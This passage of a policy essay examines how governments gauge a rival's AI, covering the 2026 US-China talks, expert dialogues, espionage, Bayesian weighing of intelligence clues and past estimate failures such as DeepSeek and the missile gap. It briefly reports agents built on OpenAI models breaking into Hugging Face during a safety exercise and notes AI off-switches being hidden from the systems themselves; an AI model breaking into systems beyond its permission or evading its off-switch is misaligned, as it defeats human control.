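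Better collection would therefore help a foreign government with only part of the problem. If it stole a Chinese laboratory's internal risk report, it would know roughly as much as METR's first team did in October. It would learn about known incidents, gaps in monitoring and tests that went badly, and would probably find, as METR did, that the situation was somewhat worse than public information suggested. It still wouldn't know whether the laboratory's next model would do what its developers intended, and it would have reason to distrust any report that gave a definite answer.

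If, as METR reasons, current models are safe mainly because they can't do enough damage, an estimate of a rival's capabilities is also an estimate of how long that protection will last. By the usual estimates, Chinese laboratories should reach the level of Anthropic's July models about three to seven months after Anthropic did. American officials could therefore get a few months' notice of the dangers in Chinese models by studying American ones closely, if American companies let them.

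## Learning from people: official talks, expert contacts and espionage

Much of what a government wants to know about a rival's AI isn't in documents or test results. An official may repeat in public that AI must stay under human control but privately think that superintelligence is a fantasy. A benchmark can't show whether China's leaders listen to a laboratory's founder, or what limits Xi would accept. To learn such things, a government needs someone who knows them to tell a diplomat, a fellow scientist or a spy.

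Satellites could count Soviet missiles during the Cold War, but they couldn't show what Soviet officials believed. In a well-known case from the early 1980s, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, reported that Soviet leaders sincerely feared a surprise nuclear attack. Many Western officials had taken the leaders' warnings for propaganda. Gordievsky also reported that KGB officers in London thought the fear was overblown but sent the alarming reports their superiors in Moscow wanted.

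### The talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Beijing they discussed AI and, according to CNAS, told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. In July Reuters reported that the two governments would soon hold their first AI talks under Trump (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026). Biden's officials had held one round, in Geneva in 2024. Chinese state media and commentators interpreted American interest in talks as fear of losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026). If Chinese officials think so too, an American offer to talk may only make them bargain harder.

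According to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the Washington summit produced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

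In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The threshold chosen would greatly affect how much each government learned. Earlier in 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a safety exercise. That incident would seem to meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

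Triolo also said that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. China has had such a rule since 2025, but the United States has no comprehensive federal one. For now, an American official on a call with a Chinese counterpart could therefore know less about accidents in American laboratories than the counterpart knows about accidents in Chinese ones.

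Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, described a further aim in a speech shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, quotes him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as expecting the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This exchange could be the most informative part of the dialogue, because a government's choice of tests shows roughly which dangers it believes in.

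On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules again, and three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC afterwards that they wanted at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but hadn't gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, at the White House, he called them "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

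### Comparing the two accounts

Each government publishes its own version of a meeting. Setting the versions side by side shows which agreements both of them stand behind.

| Reported agreement | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Government talks on AI (May) | Not in the fact sheet | Announced by the foreign ministry |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | In the fact sheet | Announced |
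| Both sides to say "super intelligence" (September) | In the fact sheet | Neither confirmed nor denied |
| Guardrails (November) | Trump's spoken remarks, without details | A general call to guard against AI's safety risks |
| Humans involved in military decisions (November) | Bessent's television interview | In no written statement |

The first row shows that leaders may have discussed a subject even if an official summary leaves it out. The American fact sheet on the May meeting, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers beef, poultry and 200 Boeing aircraft but doesn't mention AI. A Chinese spokesman, answering a question on 19 May, said the leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House probably left AI out because it was writing for American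 workers and farmers.

The evidence is strongest for the incident channel, which both governments announced, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. It is much weaker for the agreement on "super intelligence", because Xi still says "artificial intelligence" in the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting. An American official may have recorded a polite remark by Xi as consent, so the White House needn't have invented the agreement. The same could have happened with the guardrails.

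Bessent's account leaves the scope of the military understanding unclear. In the interview, which Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI shouldn't be autonomous in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the last might cover only the start of a campaign.

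For now, the military understanding is evidence of what Bessent thinks Xi accepted. No written statement after the talks mentioned it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how it would work. When Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House put that agreement in writing.

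The Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit promises greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer communication and coordination on AI's safety risks and repeats his formula about human control. He seems willing to let officials discuss AI risk and warn each other of accidents. It is unclear whether he would accept a limit on what Chinese companies build, and none of these accounts reports that Trump asked for one. Trump may not have wanted to ask, since he had told the same summit that he opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence.

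American officials who were in the room know more than this. They could see whether Xi read his remarks on AI from a card, whether he asked questions and which aide he turned to for an answer. The choice of delegates is informative too. The foreign ministry's director for North American affairs led the Chinese delegation at the Geneva talks in 2024, which suggests that Beijing saw AI risk mainly as part of its relations with Washington. If Beijing sends engineers from the cyberspace regulator to the new dialogue, it probably wants to discuss the technology.

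### What scientists tell each other

Experts can talk more freely than ministers because what they say doesn't commit their governments. Diplomats call a meeting of private citizens "Track 2", or "Track 1.5" if officials also attend in a personal capacity. Brookings and Tsinghua University have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and its members have spent part of their time agreeing on what basic terms mean. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva twice in 2023.

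The best-known series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, publishes joint statements. In Beijing in March 2024, Western scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and senior Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, agreed on a list of red lines for AI. Hinton, Bengio and Yao have all won the Turing Award. One red line was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Others were that no system should seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its developers.

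So some of China's most eminent computer scientists describe loss of control much as Western ones do, and the state let them say so in its capital. That was less obvious before 2024 than it is now. But the statement has had little visible effect on companies. Two years later Zhipu announced its "fully self-training" system, and American companies were also using AI to speed up their own research. (Both could reply that humans had approved the work.)

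Scientists who attend such meetings are also unrepresentative of their colleagues. Suppose that one in ten senior Chinese researchers worries seriously about loss of control, and that those who do are nine times as likely as the others to attend a safety dialogue. Half the Chinese guests would then be worried, and a Western visitor who took them as typical would overestimate the share of senior Chinese researchers who are worried fivefold. If guests need permission to attend, officials may skew the sample further by preferring people who make China look responsible.

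Visitors can correct for some of this. They can ask the people they meet what absent colleagues think, or interview the same people every year to look for changes. Technical conferences are better for this than safety dialogues, because people attend them for reasons other than safety. Yao Shunyu, for example, made his remark about Chinese researchers avoiding risky bets at a gathering of AI developers.

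An expert's influence on political leaders is harder to judge than the expert's opinions. Xi sent Andrew Yao a public letter in 2024 praising his work as a teacher and scientist, so Yao clearly has some standing with the leadership, but that doesn't mean Xi asks him about superintelligence. Foreign scientists who know Yao might have some idea whether Xi does, so it would be reasonable for governments to ask them.

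### Rules that keep people apart

Both governments make such contact harder. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe on their return whom they had met. The Information reported the next month that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. China's counter-espionage law, which legislators widened in 2023, covers any documents or data that bear on national security, so a Chinese engineer can't easily know whether it covers a chat about a training run.

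These limits add to the selection problem. A retired professor can still fly to a conference in Europe, but the person who runs DeepSeek's training probably can't, so foreigners hear mainly from people who know less about current models.

American rules are looser but also discourage contact. If an engineer explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in California, export law treats it as an export to China. Published research is exempt, but someone who isn't sure what the exemption covers may prefer to say nothing. A 2020 proclamation bars entry to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. Americans with security clearances must report close foreign contacts, so they have a reason to avoid contacts that would mean paperwork and might hurt their careers.

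A bill before the Senate would add another deterrent. Section 604, in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would stop one intelligence fund from paying for analytic collaboration by non-profits that take money from foreign governments. The only exception is for the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Foreign money in intelligence analysis is a reasonable worry, but the rule would also exclude a think tank with a Japanese or Norwegian government grant, and such institutes often employ the people who know Chinese scientists personally.

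### What spies could add

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, told The Washington Times (2025) that American intelligence had historically not watched technological and economic targets closely enough. He had a reason to say this, since he was explaining why the agency should do more, but it is believable because the agencies spent decades concentrating on armies and terrorists. The newspaper noted that DeepSeek's success early that year had surprised OpenAI, which had far more reason than the CIA to follow Chinese models.

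A source inside a Chinese laboratory could report the scores of an unreleased model, or whether anyone has ever stopped a training run for safety reasons. A source in the Party could say whether Xi's advisers discuss superintelligence when no foreigners are present. Intercepted communications could provide some of the same facts in the speakers' own words, with the advantage that the speakers weren't addressing an intelligence officer. But intercepts also capture boasts, mistakes and guesses, such as an engineer telling a friend that AGI is a year away.

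Private laboratories are difficult targets for espionage. Their secrets go out of date within months, but a good source can take years to develop. Leading researchers already earn a lot, so money tempts them less than a junior official. Few people in a small company see its most important results. The staff also know little about the state's intentions, and the officials who know more about them may not understand the models.

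The United States has long said that it collects foreign companies' secrets only for national security, not to help American companies compete. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi promised that neither government would support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. A report on how dangerous a Chinese model is would stay within that promise, but it would be hard to reconcile the promise with the government giving the model's training recipe to an American laboratory.

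### The argument for human sources

Thomas Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, thinks AI will make human sources more valuable. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), published in the CIA's journal in March, gives his own views, not the agency's. One of his arguments is that AI makes satellite analysis and other technical collection cheap for everybody, so a state's advantage will come mainly from what machines can't collect. His examples include leaders' intentions and the "off-switches" for AI systems, which developers would have to hide from the systems themselves.

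He also expects AI to flood communications with fakes. He imagines a country that generates ten fake phone calls for every real one of interest, and suggests that a human source could say which are real. The source would have to be very accurate. One who judged nine calls in ten correctly would accept ten fakes for every nine real calls, so more than half of the calls accepted as real would be fake.

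Mulligan acknowledges that AI helps dishonest sources invent plausible reports and helps security services search surveillance footage for spies. Human sources may therefore become both more valuable and much harder to run, and he doesn't try to show that the added value outweighs the added difficulty. He also complains that CIA officers abroad might not recognise useful information about AI if they heard it. He wants all of them to have basic training in the subject, so that they know to listen for topics such as loss-of-control incidents, model security and the evasion of export controls.

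He adds that many people who work on AI are conflicted about it, and that some will care more about the danger to humanity than about which country wins. He proposes that officers tell them that only the United States can ensure that AI is developed with care. Chinese engineers who follow American news might doubt this. If the approach did work, it would create the same selection problem among secret sources, because people who came forward out of fear of AI would tend to send frightening reports.

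### Objections to stealing AGI

CNAS goes further and recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China builds it first. The case for preparing is that if AGI gave China a large and lasting advantage, the United States would want to copy the technology quickly, and it couldn't improvise such an operation in a week. Preparing to reverse engineer a foreign model is also fairly harmless, since testers already study models that Chinese companies publish.

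Preparing to steal a model is riskier. A Chinese official who discovered foreign hackers in a laboratory close to AGI couldn't tell whether they had come to copy the model or destroy it, because the same access would allow either. The CNAS list of recommendations would not reassure him, because although it includes diplomatic channels with China, it also proposes a scenario exercise about American intervention to keep China from getting AGI at all. A stolen model would also come without the people who know its faults, so the thief might be running a system that nobody on his side can control.

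Espionage also damages the open contacts that supply much of the information. If China caught one American scientist working for the CIA at an AI safety conference, it could stop its researchers from attending any such conference. The contacts lost would mostly be with researchers who were already willing to talk.

Finally, innocent people can come under suspicion. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage and technology theft. Prosecutors dropped several cases against academics, including one against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). They found that 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Frightened people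 may have been more likely to answer, but even half those figures would be serious. American AI laboratories rely heavily on researchers born in China, so a campaign that drove them out could give China more expertise than it could get through spying.

The objections don't all apply to every kind of spying. Asking a well-placed official what the Politburo believes is much less likely to start a war than breaking into a data centre, and stolen software wouldn't answer that question.

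### Asking companies at home

A government can also learn about foreign AI from AI developers in its own country. American companies can see in their records when foreign customers try to distil their models or use them for hacking. Their researchers can read a Chinese technical paper and judge quickly whether the method would work. Some hear gossip from former colleagues in Chinese laboratories.

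According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, section 701 of the Senate bill would create a three-year pilot in which the National Security Agency's AI Security Center helps share intelligence and threat information with frontier AI developers. Section 704 would have the centre offer companies and academics a research test-bed, including for testing models before release. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate in August 2026.

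The committee describes the pilot's purpose as getting information to developers. That should help them protect their weights, but the pilot doesn't require them to tell the government anything in return, and they may be cautious about volunteering information. After Anthropic was forced to withdraw two models in June, a company might reasonably wonder what officials would do with a frank account of its next model. A developer that wants lighter regulation also benefits if China seems close behind, so agencies should ask developers for their records as well as their opinions.

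China's government has fewer such problems, since it can order its companies to report and can question their staff when they return from abroad. The American bill relies more on people moving between agencies and companies. Section 605 would set up fellowships for intelligence employees to work at technology companies and then return to their agencies. Someone who had spent a year in a laboratory would at least recognise a valuable rumour about a training run, the skill Mulligan worries that CIA officers lack.

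## Combining the evidence, and how past estimates failed

A single source rarely settles a question about a rival's AI, so a government usually has to combine weaker clues, such as a rumour from a conference, a picture of a busy data centre and some researchers going quiet. Each could have an innocent explanation. The arithmetic for combining them is simple, but most of the numbers that go into it are guesses.

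### Weighing a clue

Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a rival runs a secret superintelligence project at 10%. Several of the rival's leading AI researchers then stop publishing within a few months. The analyst puts the chance of this happening at 60% if there is a project and 20% if there isn't, since researchers also stop publishing when they found companies or join secretive ones.

Among 100 countries in the same position, ten would have a project, and researchers would go quiet in six of those. Researchers would also go quiet in 18 of the 90 countries without a project. So six of the 24 countries where researchers went quiet would have a project, and the analyst should now put the probability of a project at 25%.

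The general rule, which goes back to the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, is

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the sign if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Here it is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 3 gives 3 to 9, or a 25% chance.

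A second sign of equal strength, such as an unexplained order for cooling equipment, would bring the odds to 9 to 9, or 50%. This works only if the two signs are independent, meaning that once we know whether there is a project, seeing one sign doesn't make the other more likely. A newspaper story about the missing researchers isn't independent, because their absence would prompt it with or without a project. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the estimate stays at 25%.

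Many real clues overlap only in part. If the same researchers also cancel their conference talks, the cancellations partly repeat the earlier evidence. An analyst might put the probability of the cancellations at 0.8 if there is a project and 0.6 if there isn't, which would raise the estimated probability of a project from 25% to only 31%.

People tend to think hard about how likely a sign is if their hypothesis is true, and forget to consider how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. A sign that fits a frightening hypothesis perfectly is no evidence for it if it fits the ordinary explanation just as well. If researchers go quiet for ordinary reasons 40% of the time rather than 20%, their silence raises the probability of the hypothesis from 10% to only 14%.

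An analyst's starting estimate matters as much. After two independent signs, an analyst who started at 2% should be at 16%, while one who started at 30% should be at 79%. Experts who disagree about whether China is racing to AGI can therefore read the same report correctly and still disagree.

### What silence is worth

Finding nothing is also evidence. Suppose ten of 100 countries have a project, and agencies that search for a real one find it 70% of the time. If there are no false alarms, they would find nothing in the 90 countries without a project and in three of the ten with one. A country where they find nothing would then have a three in 93, or about 3%, chance of having a project, down from 10% before the search.

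If a search that catches only 20% of real projects finds nothing, the chance that a project exists falls only from 10% to about 8% (eight in 98). Before searching, agencies should therefore estimate how likely they are to find a project if one exists, because it is tempting to adjust the estimate later. Repeating the same search adds little, since whatever hid a project the first time would probably hide it again.

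The arithmetic rules out a mistake that American analysts made about Iraq. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded in a joint estimate that Iraq had continued its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) explains that the agencies had in mind Saddam Hussein's record of deception and his obstruction of UN inspectors. American troops found no such programmes after the invasion. In 2005, a presidential commission concluded that analysts had read the lack of evidence as a sign of concealment.

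But if finding weapons would have raised the probability, failing to find them had to lower it. A rival who hides things well makes an empty search less informative, but can't turn it into evidence of guilt. (The quiet researchers are a different case, because they would normally be publishing.)

### Probability and confidence

American analysts have to express such numbers in set phrases. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), sets out a seven-step scale: almost no chance (1–5%), very unlikely (5–20%), unlikely (20–45%), roughly even chance (45–55%), likely (55–80%), very likely (80–95%) and almost certain (95–99%). The scale gives the following for the secret project.

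| What the analyst knows | Likelihood ratio | Probability | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | None | 10% | Very unlikely |
| One sign | 3 | 25% | Unlikely |
| One sign and its echo | 3 × 1 | 25% | Unlikely |
| Two independent signs | 3 × 3 | 50% | Roughly even chance |
| A good search (70%) found nothing | 0.3 | 3% | Almost no chance |
| A poor search (20%) found nothing | 0.8 | 8% | Very unlikely |

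The phrases prevent some misunderstandings but lose information. An analyst who started at 21% and then saw a sign with a likelihood ratio of 3 would move to 44%, but would still call the project "unlikely" in the report.

The directive separates probability, which is how likely something is, from confidence, which is how good the basis for that judgement is. Two analysts may both give a 50% chance that a laboratory has begun a giant training run. A single good report could move the estimate to 20% or 90% for an analyst with no sources, but it would barely change the estimate of one who has followed the laboratory for years. Because readers confuse the two, the directive forbids analysts to state a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

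The rule has not ended the confusion. Staff of the agencies' own National Intelligence University (2024) complain in a 2019 paper, which ODNI released five years later, that the directive never defined the confidence levels. Agencies set different criteria, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The paper's example of a nonsensical judgement is that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow, with low confidence. That criticism is usually right, because poor evidence can't justify near-certainty about an unusual event. But an analyst with hardly any sources could sensibly say that Sylvania almost certainly won't invade tomorrow, because invasions are rare.

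Percentages would be clearer. According to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency tried them in two of its main publications in 1976. According to the National Intelligence University, the agency also used letters to grade its sources but later dropped the experiment.

Other parts of the directive are probably more useful for intelligence on AI. Analysts must state the assumptions their argument depends on, assess other explanations, and say what signs would change their minds. They must also tell readers when a judgement has changed. A bill that the Senate Intelligence Committee approved in 2026 would write these standards into law.

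### The DeepSeek surprise

DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration. A week later Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, according to Mok in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. Meyer (2025) wrote in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* that the new administration appeared as surprised as investors.

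DeepSeek had hidden very little. In *The Madness of High-Flyer*, a May 2023 interview with 暗涌Waves, Liang Wenfeng said his hedge fund had set up a company called DeepSeek to build large AI models. The fund was then the only Chinese company outside the technology giants with 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, according to a profile in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*.

In May 2024 DeepSeek's V2 model started a price war in China because it cost about a seventieth as much to run as OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. The V2 paper described a new design that cut the memory the model needed, and a former OpenAI employee copied V2's training set-up for his own models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that Chinese models would become a force like Chinese drones and electric cars. Institutional Investor points out that by January 2025 DeepSeek had published more than ten papers, and Bloomberg and the Financial Times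 had covered its work.

Liang had even explained the strategy in a July 2024 interview. He said that the best Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones for the same result, and that DeepSeek was trying to close that gap. He added that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for DeepSeek, but money never had been. That November DeepSeek previewed R1, and ChinaTalk called the company "the Chinese AI lab to watch".

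Many people had noticed DeepSeek. Amy Zegart, who studies intelligence at Stanford, told the Hoover Institution (2025) that the university's AI faculty had followed the company for a couple of years and weren't surprised. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot by the autumn of 2024, according to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*.

Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations nonetheless said they were surprised, and Zegart says the CIA was too. Mark Warner, the vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, is the best witness because he sees classified reports. He said the intelligence agencies were "caught off guard", according to Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*.

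The number of technology companies in China is a weak excuse for not watching the ones that build large models. ChinaTalk's profile counted only seven such start-ups, and the American agencies' main budget request for fiscal 2027 is $81.9 billion, which would surely cover an analyst for each.

The Cipher Brief's own list of missed signs is less convincing. It includes DeepSeek's 1,950-square-metre office and the vouchers for computing power that its home city, Hangzhou, offers to model developers. Many unsuccessful companies also had offices and subsidies, so these signs have likelihood ratios close to 1. The V2 paper was much better evidence, because very few companies could have written it.

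Langan Riekhof and Lin give two reasons for the surprise. Officials didn't talk often enough to researchers who had a more accurate picture, and China analysts assumed that better AI always needed better chips. The analysts didn't imagine that engineers short of chips would write software to get more out of the ones they had, an old technique that had become less popular as computing power got cheaper.

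OpenAI's experience suggests that the second reason mattered a great deal. Katrina Mulligan, who manages its relations with national-security agencies, described that experience at a conference covered by The Washington Times (2025). She said that before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, it told senior officials it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, and that DeepSeek caught up five months later. The estimate was right, but OpenAI hadn't expected the first company to catch up to be Chinese.

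This was mostly a failure of attention. Better spying would have helped only with details, such as how many chips DeepSeek had, which a source inside the company could have confirmed. DeepSeek admitted to 10,000 A100s, while the analyst Dylan Patel guessed that it had at least 50,000 of a newer type, which could mean about 15 times as much computing power.

Observers also paid too little attention after the release. Many commentators reported that DeepSeek had built its model for less than $6 million, although the company said in its technical report that this figure covered only the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, and left out earlier research and experiments.

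Most proposed reforms are meant to direct attention. The Cipher Brief article proposed a techno-economic intelligence centre, yearly public assessments of important technologies, and fewer obstacles for analysts who want to talk to American companies. Agencies treated these conversations as foreign intelligence collection, so they needed careful review. Langan Riekhof and Lin recommend that scientists work under a rival's constraints to see what they would invent, and that someone in government be assigned to argue for the unlikely outcome. The Senate committee wants quicker security clearances, or one-off access to secrets, for leading AI developers and researchers.

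Michael Kuiken, a member of the commission that advises Congress on China, went further. He told Axios that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time and shouldn't rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. This is sensible advice for preparing for surprises, but he used it to argue for a crash programme to build AGI. A government that always assumes its rival is further ahead than the evidence shows will eventually rush to beat a rival that isn't racing.

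### Surprised again

In June 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that China and Japan had come closer to the best American models faster than the intelligence agencies had expected. The agencies' forecasts aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether they were wrong by weeks or by a year. The claim about Japan is weak, since the system in question switches between publicly available models, many of them presumably American.

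The Chinese half mainly concerns Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which Axios ranked alongside GPT-5.5 based on one leaderboard. CAISI's tests the following month found it level with an older OpenAI model. In May, The Decoder had reported CAISI's finding that the gap was widening, so officials who relied on that finding had reason to be surprised in June. Kimi K3 also surprised Silicon Valley when it came out in July, according to The Korea Times.

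One possible explanation is that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, as a House Homeland Security Committee report (2026) finds. If that is right, a forecast based only on China's own chips and researchers would underestimate how fast China advances.

American analysts made a similar mistake about the first Soviet atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union tested in August 1949. Langan Riekhof and Lin write that the test came at least five years earlier than intelligence estimates had anticipated. This slightly exaggerates the error. The CIA memorandum they cite, from July 1948, gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one, so the test came before even the earliest date. Soviet scientists had worked from designs that spies such as Klaus Fuchs took from the American project.

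### The German atomic project

Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and for much of the war Allied scientists feared that Germany would build the first atomic bomb. Germany had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists, and uranium mines in occupied Czechoslovakia. From 1940 it also controlled a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which some reactors use. All this was good evidence that Germany could start a bomb programme but poor evidence that it had a large one, because a small research project would have used the same people and materials.

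The German project was in fact small. In 1942 the army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and Heisenberg's group carried on with reactor experiments. British analysts had largely worked this out by early 1944, but the Americans wanted proof.

They got it from the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies across Europe. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of one of Heisenberg's colleagues and concluded that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Goudsmit's memoir, *Alsos* (1947), also describes a false alarm. A German company had removed a large stock of thorium, a possible nuclear fuel, from Paris. The investigators feared it was for a bomb until they learned that the company hoped to use it in toothpaste.

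The Allies overestimated a rival because they assumed that its ability to begin the work meant it had made progress. Analysts could make the same mistake about a Chinese laboratory that has famous researchers and a founder who talks about superintelligence.

The comparison fails in two ways. Anyone can download a Chinese model and test it, but nobody in Washington could try out a German reactor. Building a bomb also required enormous special-purpose factories, so once the Allies knew that Germany had none, they knew it had no bomb. A secret AI project, however, could use the same data centres as an online shop, and captured papers would not show that every such building was harmless.

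### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many Americans believed the Soviets were far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960.

The agencies' estimates varied with their interests. In June 1961 the joint estimate was that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 operational missile launchers. Air Force intelligence thought there were about 120, and the Air Force wanted more missiles of its own. The Army and Navy, which would have had to compete with the Air Force for money, thought there were only a few.

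The first successful American spy satellite had dropped its film back to earth in August 1960. A few pictures couldn't settle the matter, because the missiles might have been somewhere the satellites hadn't photographed yet. As the satellites covered more of the country without finding many launchers, a large hidden force became less likely. The early Soviet missiles were so big that they travelled by rail, so analysts knew to look along railway lines. In September 1961 an estimate that has since been declassified, NIE 11-8/1-61, cut the figure to between 10 and 25, which historians now think was still too high.

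Arguments about Soviet intentions had never achieved this. The lesson for AI is that when fear is influencing the estimates, analysts should look for something physical to count, most obviously chips and power stations.

But a launcher was very nearly the capability itself, unlike a data centre. The 1961 pictures also stayed useful for months because launch sites took a long time to build.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

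In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons. It then expanded its secret programme to make them, much of it inside Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes a network of institutes and factories that employed tens of thousands of people.

Western agencies had suspicions, particularly after an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but little idea of the programme's scale. A plant for growing dangerous bacteria looks much like one for making vaccines, so satellite pictures had likelihood ratios near 1. The breakthrough came when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme from the inside. Ken Alibek, the organisation's former deputy head,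 moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of what Pasechnik had said.

The programme shows that a large project can stay mostly hidden for well over a decade if its buildings have an innocent use. An analyst in 1985 who concluded from the lack of proof that there was no programme would have been greatly overestimating the agencies' chance of detecting one.

An AI project of that size would be harder to hide in some respects, because it would have to buy scarce chips and take researchers away from work that colleagues abroad follow. Soviet biologists, by contrast, had never been free to publish or travel. But AI is the harder case overall because information about it goes out of date faster. Pasechnik defected 17 years after the treaty, and his information was still valuable. A defector's account of a Chinese training run would be of only historical interest after just two years.

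### Recurring errors

Analysts call it "mirror-imaging" when they assume that a rival thinks as they do. American observers did this when they expected Chinese engineers to need the same chips as American engineers. President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but many Soviet officials assumed that the Americans were cheating, as the Soviets were. Alibek writes in his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), that he believed this until he visited the American sites in 1991 and found them abandoned or converted.

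Exercises in which officials play the rival are supposed to help them understand it. Langan Riekhof and Lin warn that these exercises fail when the players don't know the rival's culture well and so act as they themselves would. An American who expects superintelligence to determine the course of the century could easily play Xi as if he believed the same.

Deception can make an estimate too high or too low. Khrushchev wanted to appear to have many missiles. Soviet doctors and officials blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on infected meat, which some distinguished American scientists found plausible. Analysts therefore have to ask which way a rival would want to mislead them. A Chinese company that is selling shares has reason to exaggerate its progress towards AGI, and one that buys smuggled chips has reason to understate how many it has. A state running a secret project might do both, boasting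 about its public models so that nobody looks for the secret one.

Pressure from policymakers is harder to prove. The 2005 commission on Iraq found no evidence that politicians had made analysts change their conclusions, but found that analysts worked in a climate that discouraged doubt. Directive 203 prohibits shaping analysis to support a policy and gives analysts an ombudsman to complain to, but these measures offer little protection against dismissal.

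In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, removed the two heads of the council that writes the agencies' joint estimates. The council had recently contradicted Trump's claim that Venezuela's government was directing a criminal gang. Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. One of the two was Langan Riekhof, whose paper on surprise came out a year later. Buchanan says a political activist also got the National Security Agency's chief AI officer fired. These cases could discourage analysts from reporting that China is further behind or further ahead than the White House says.

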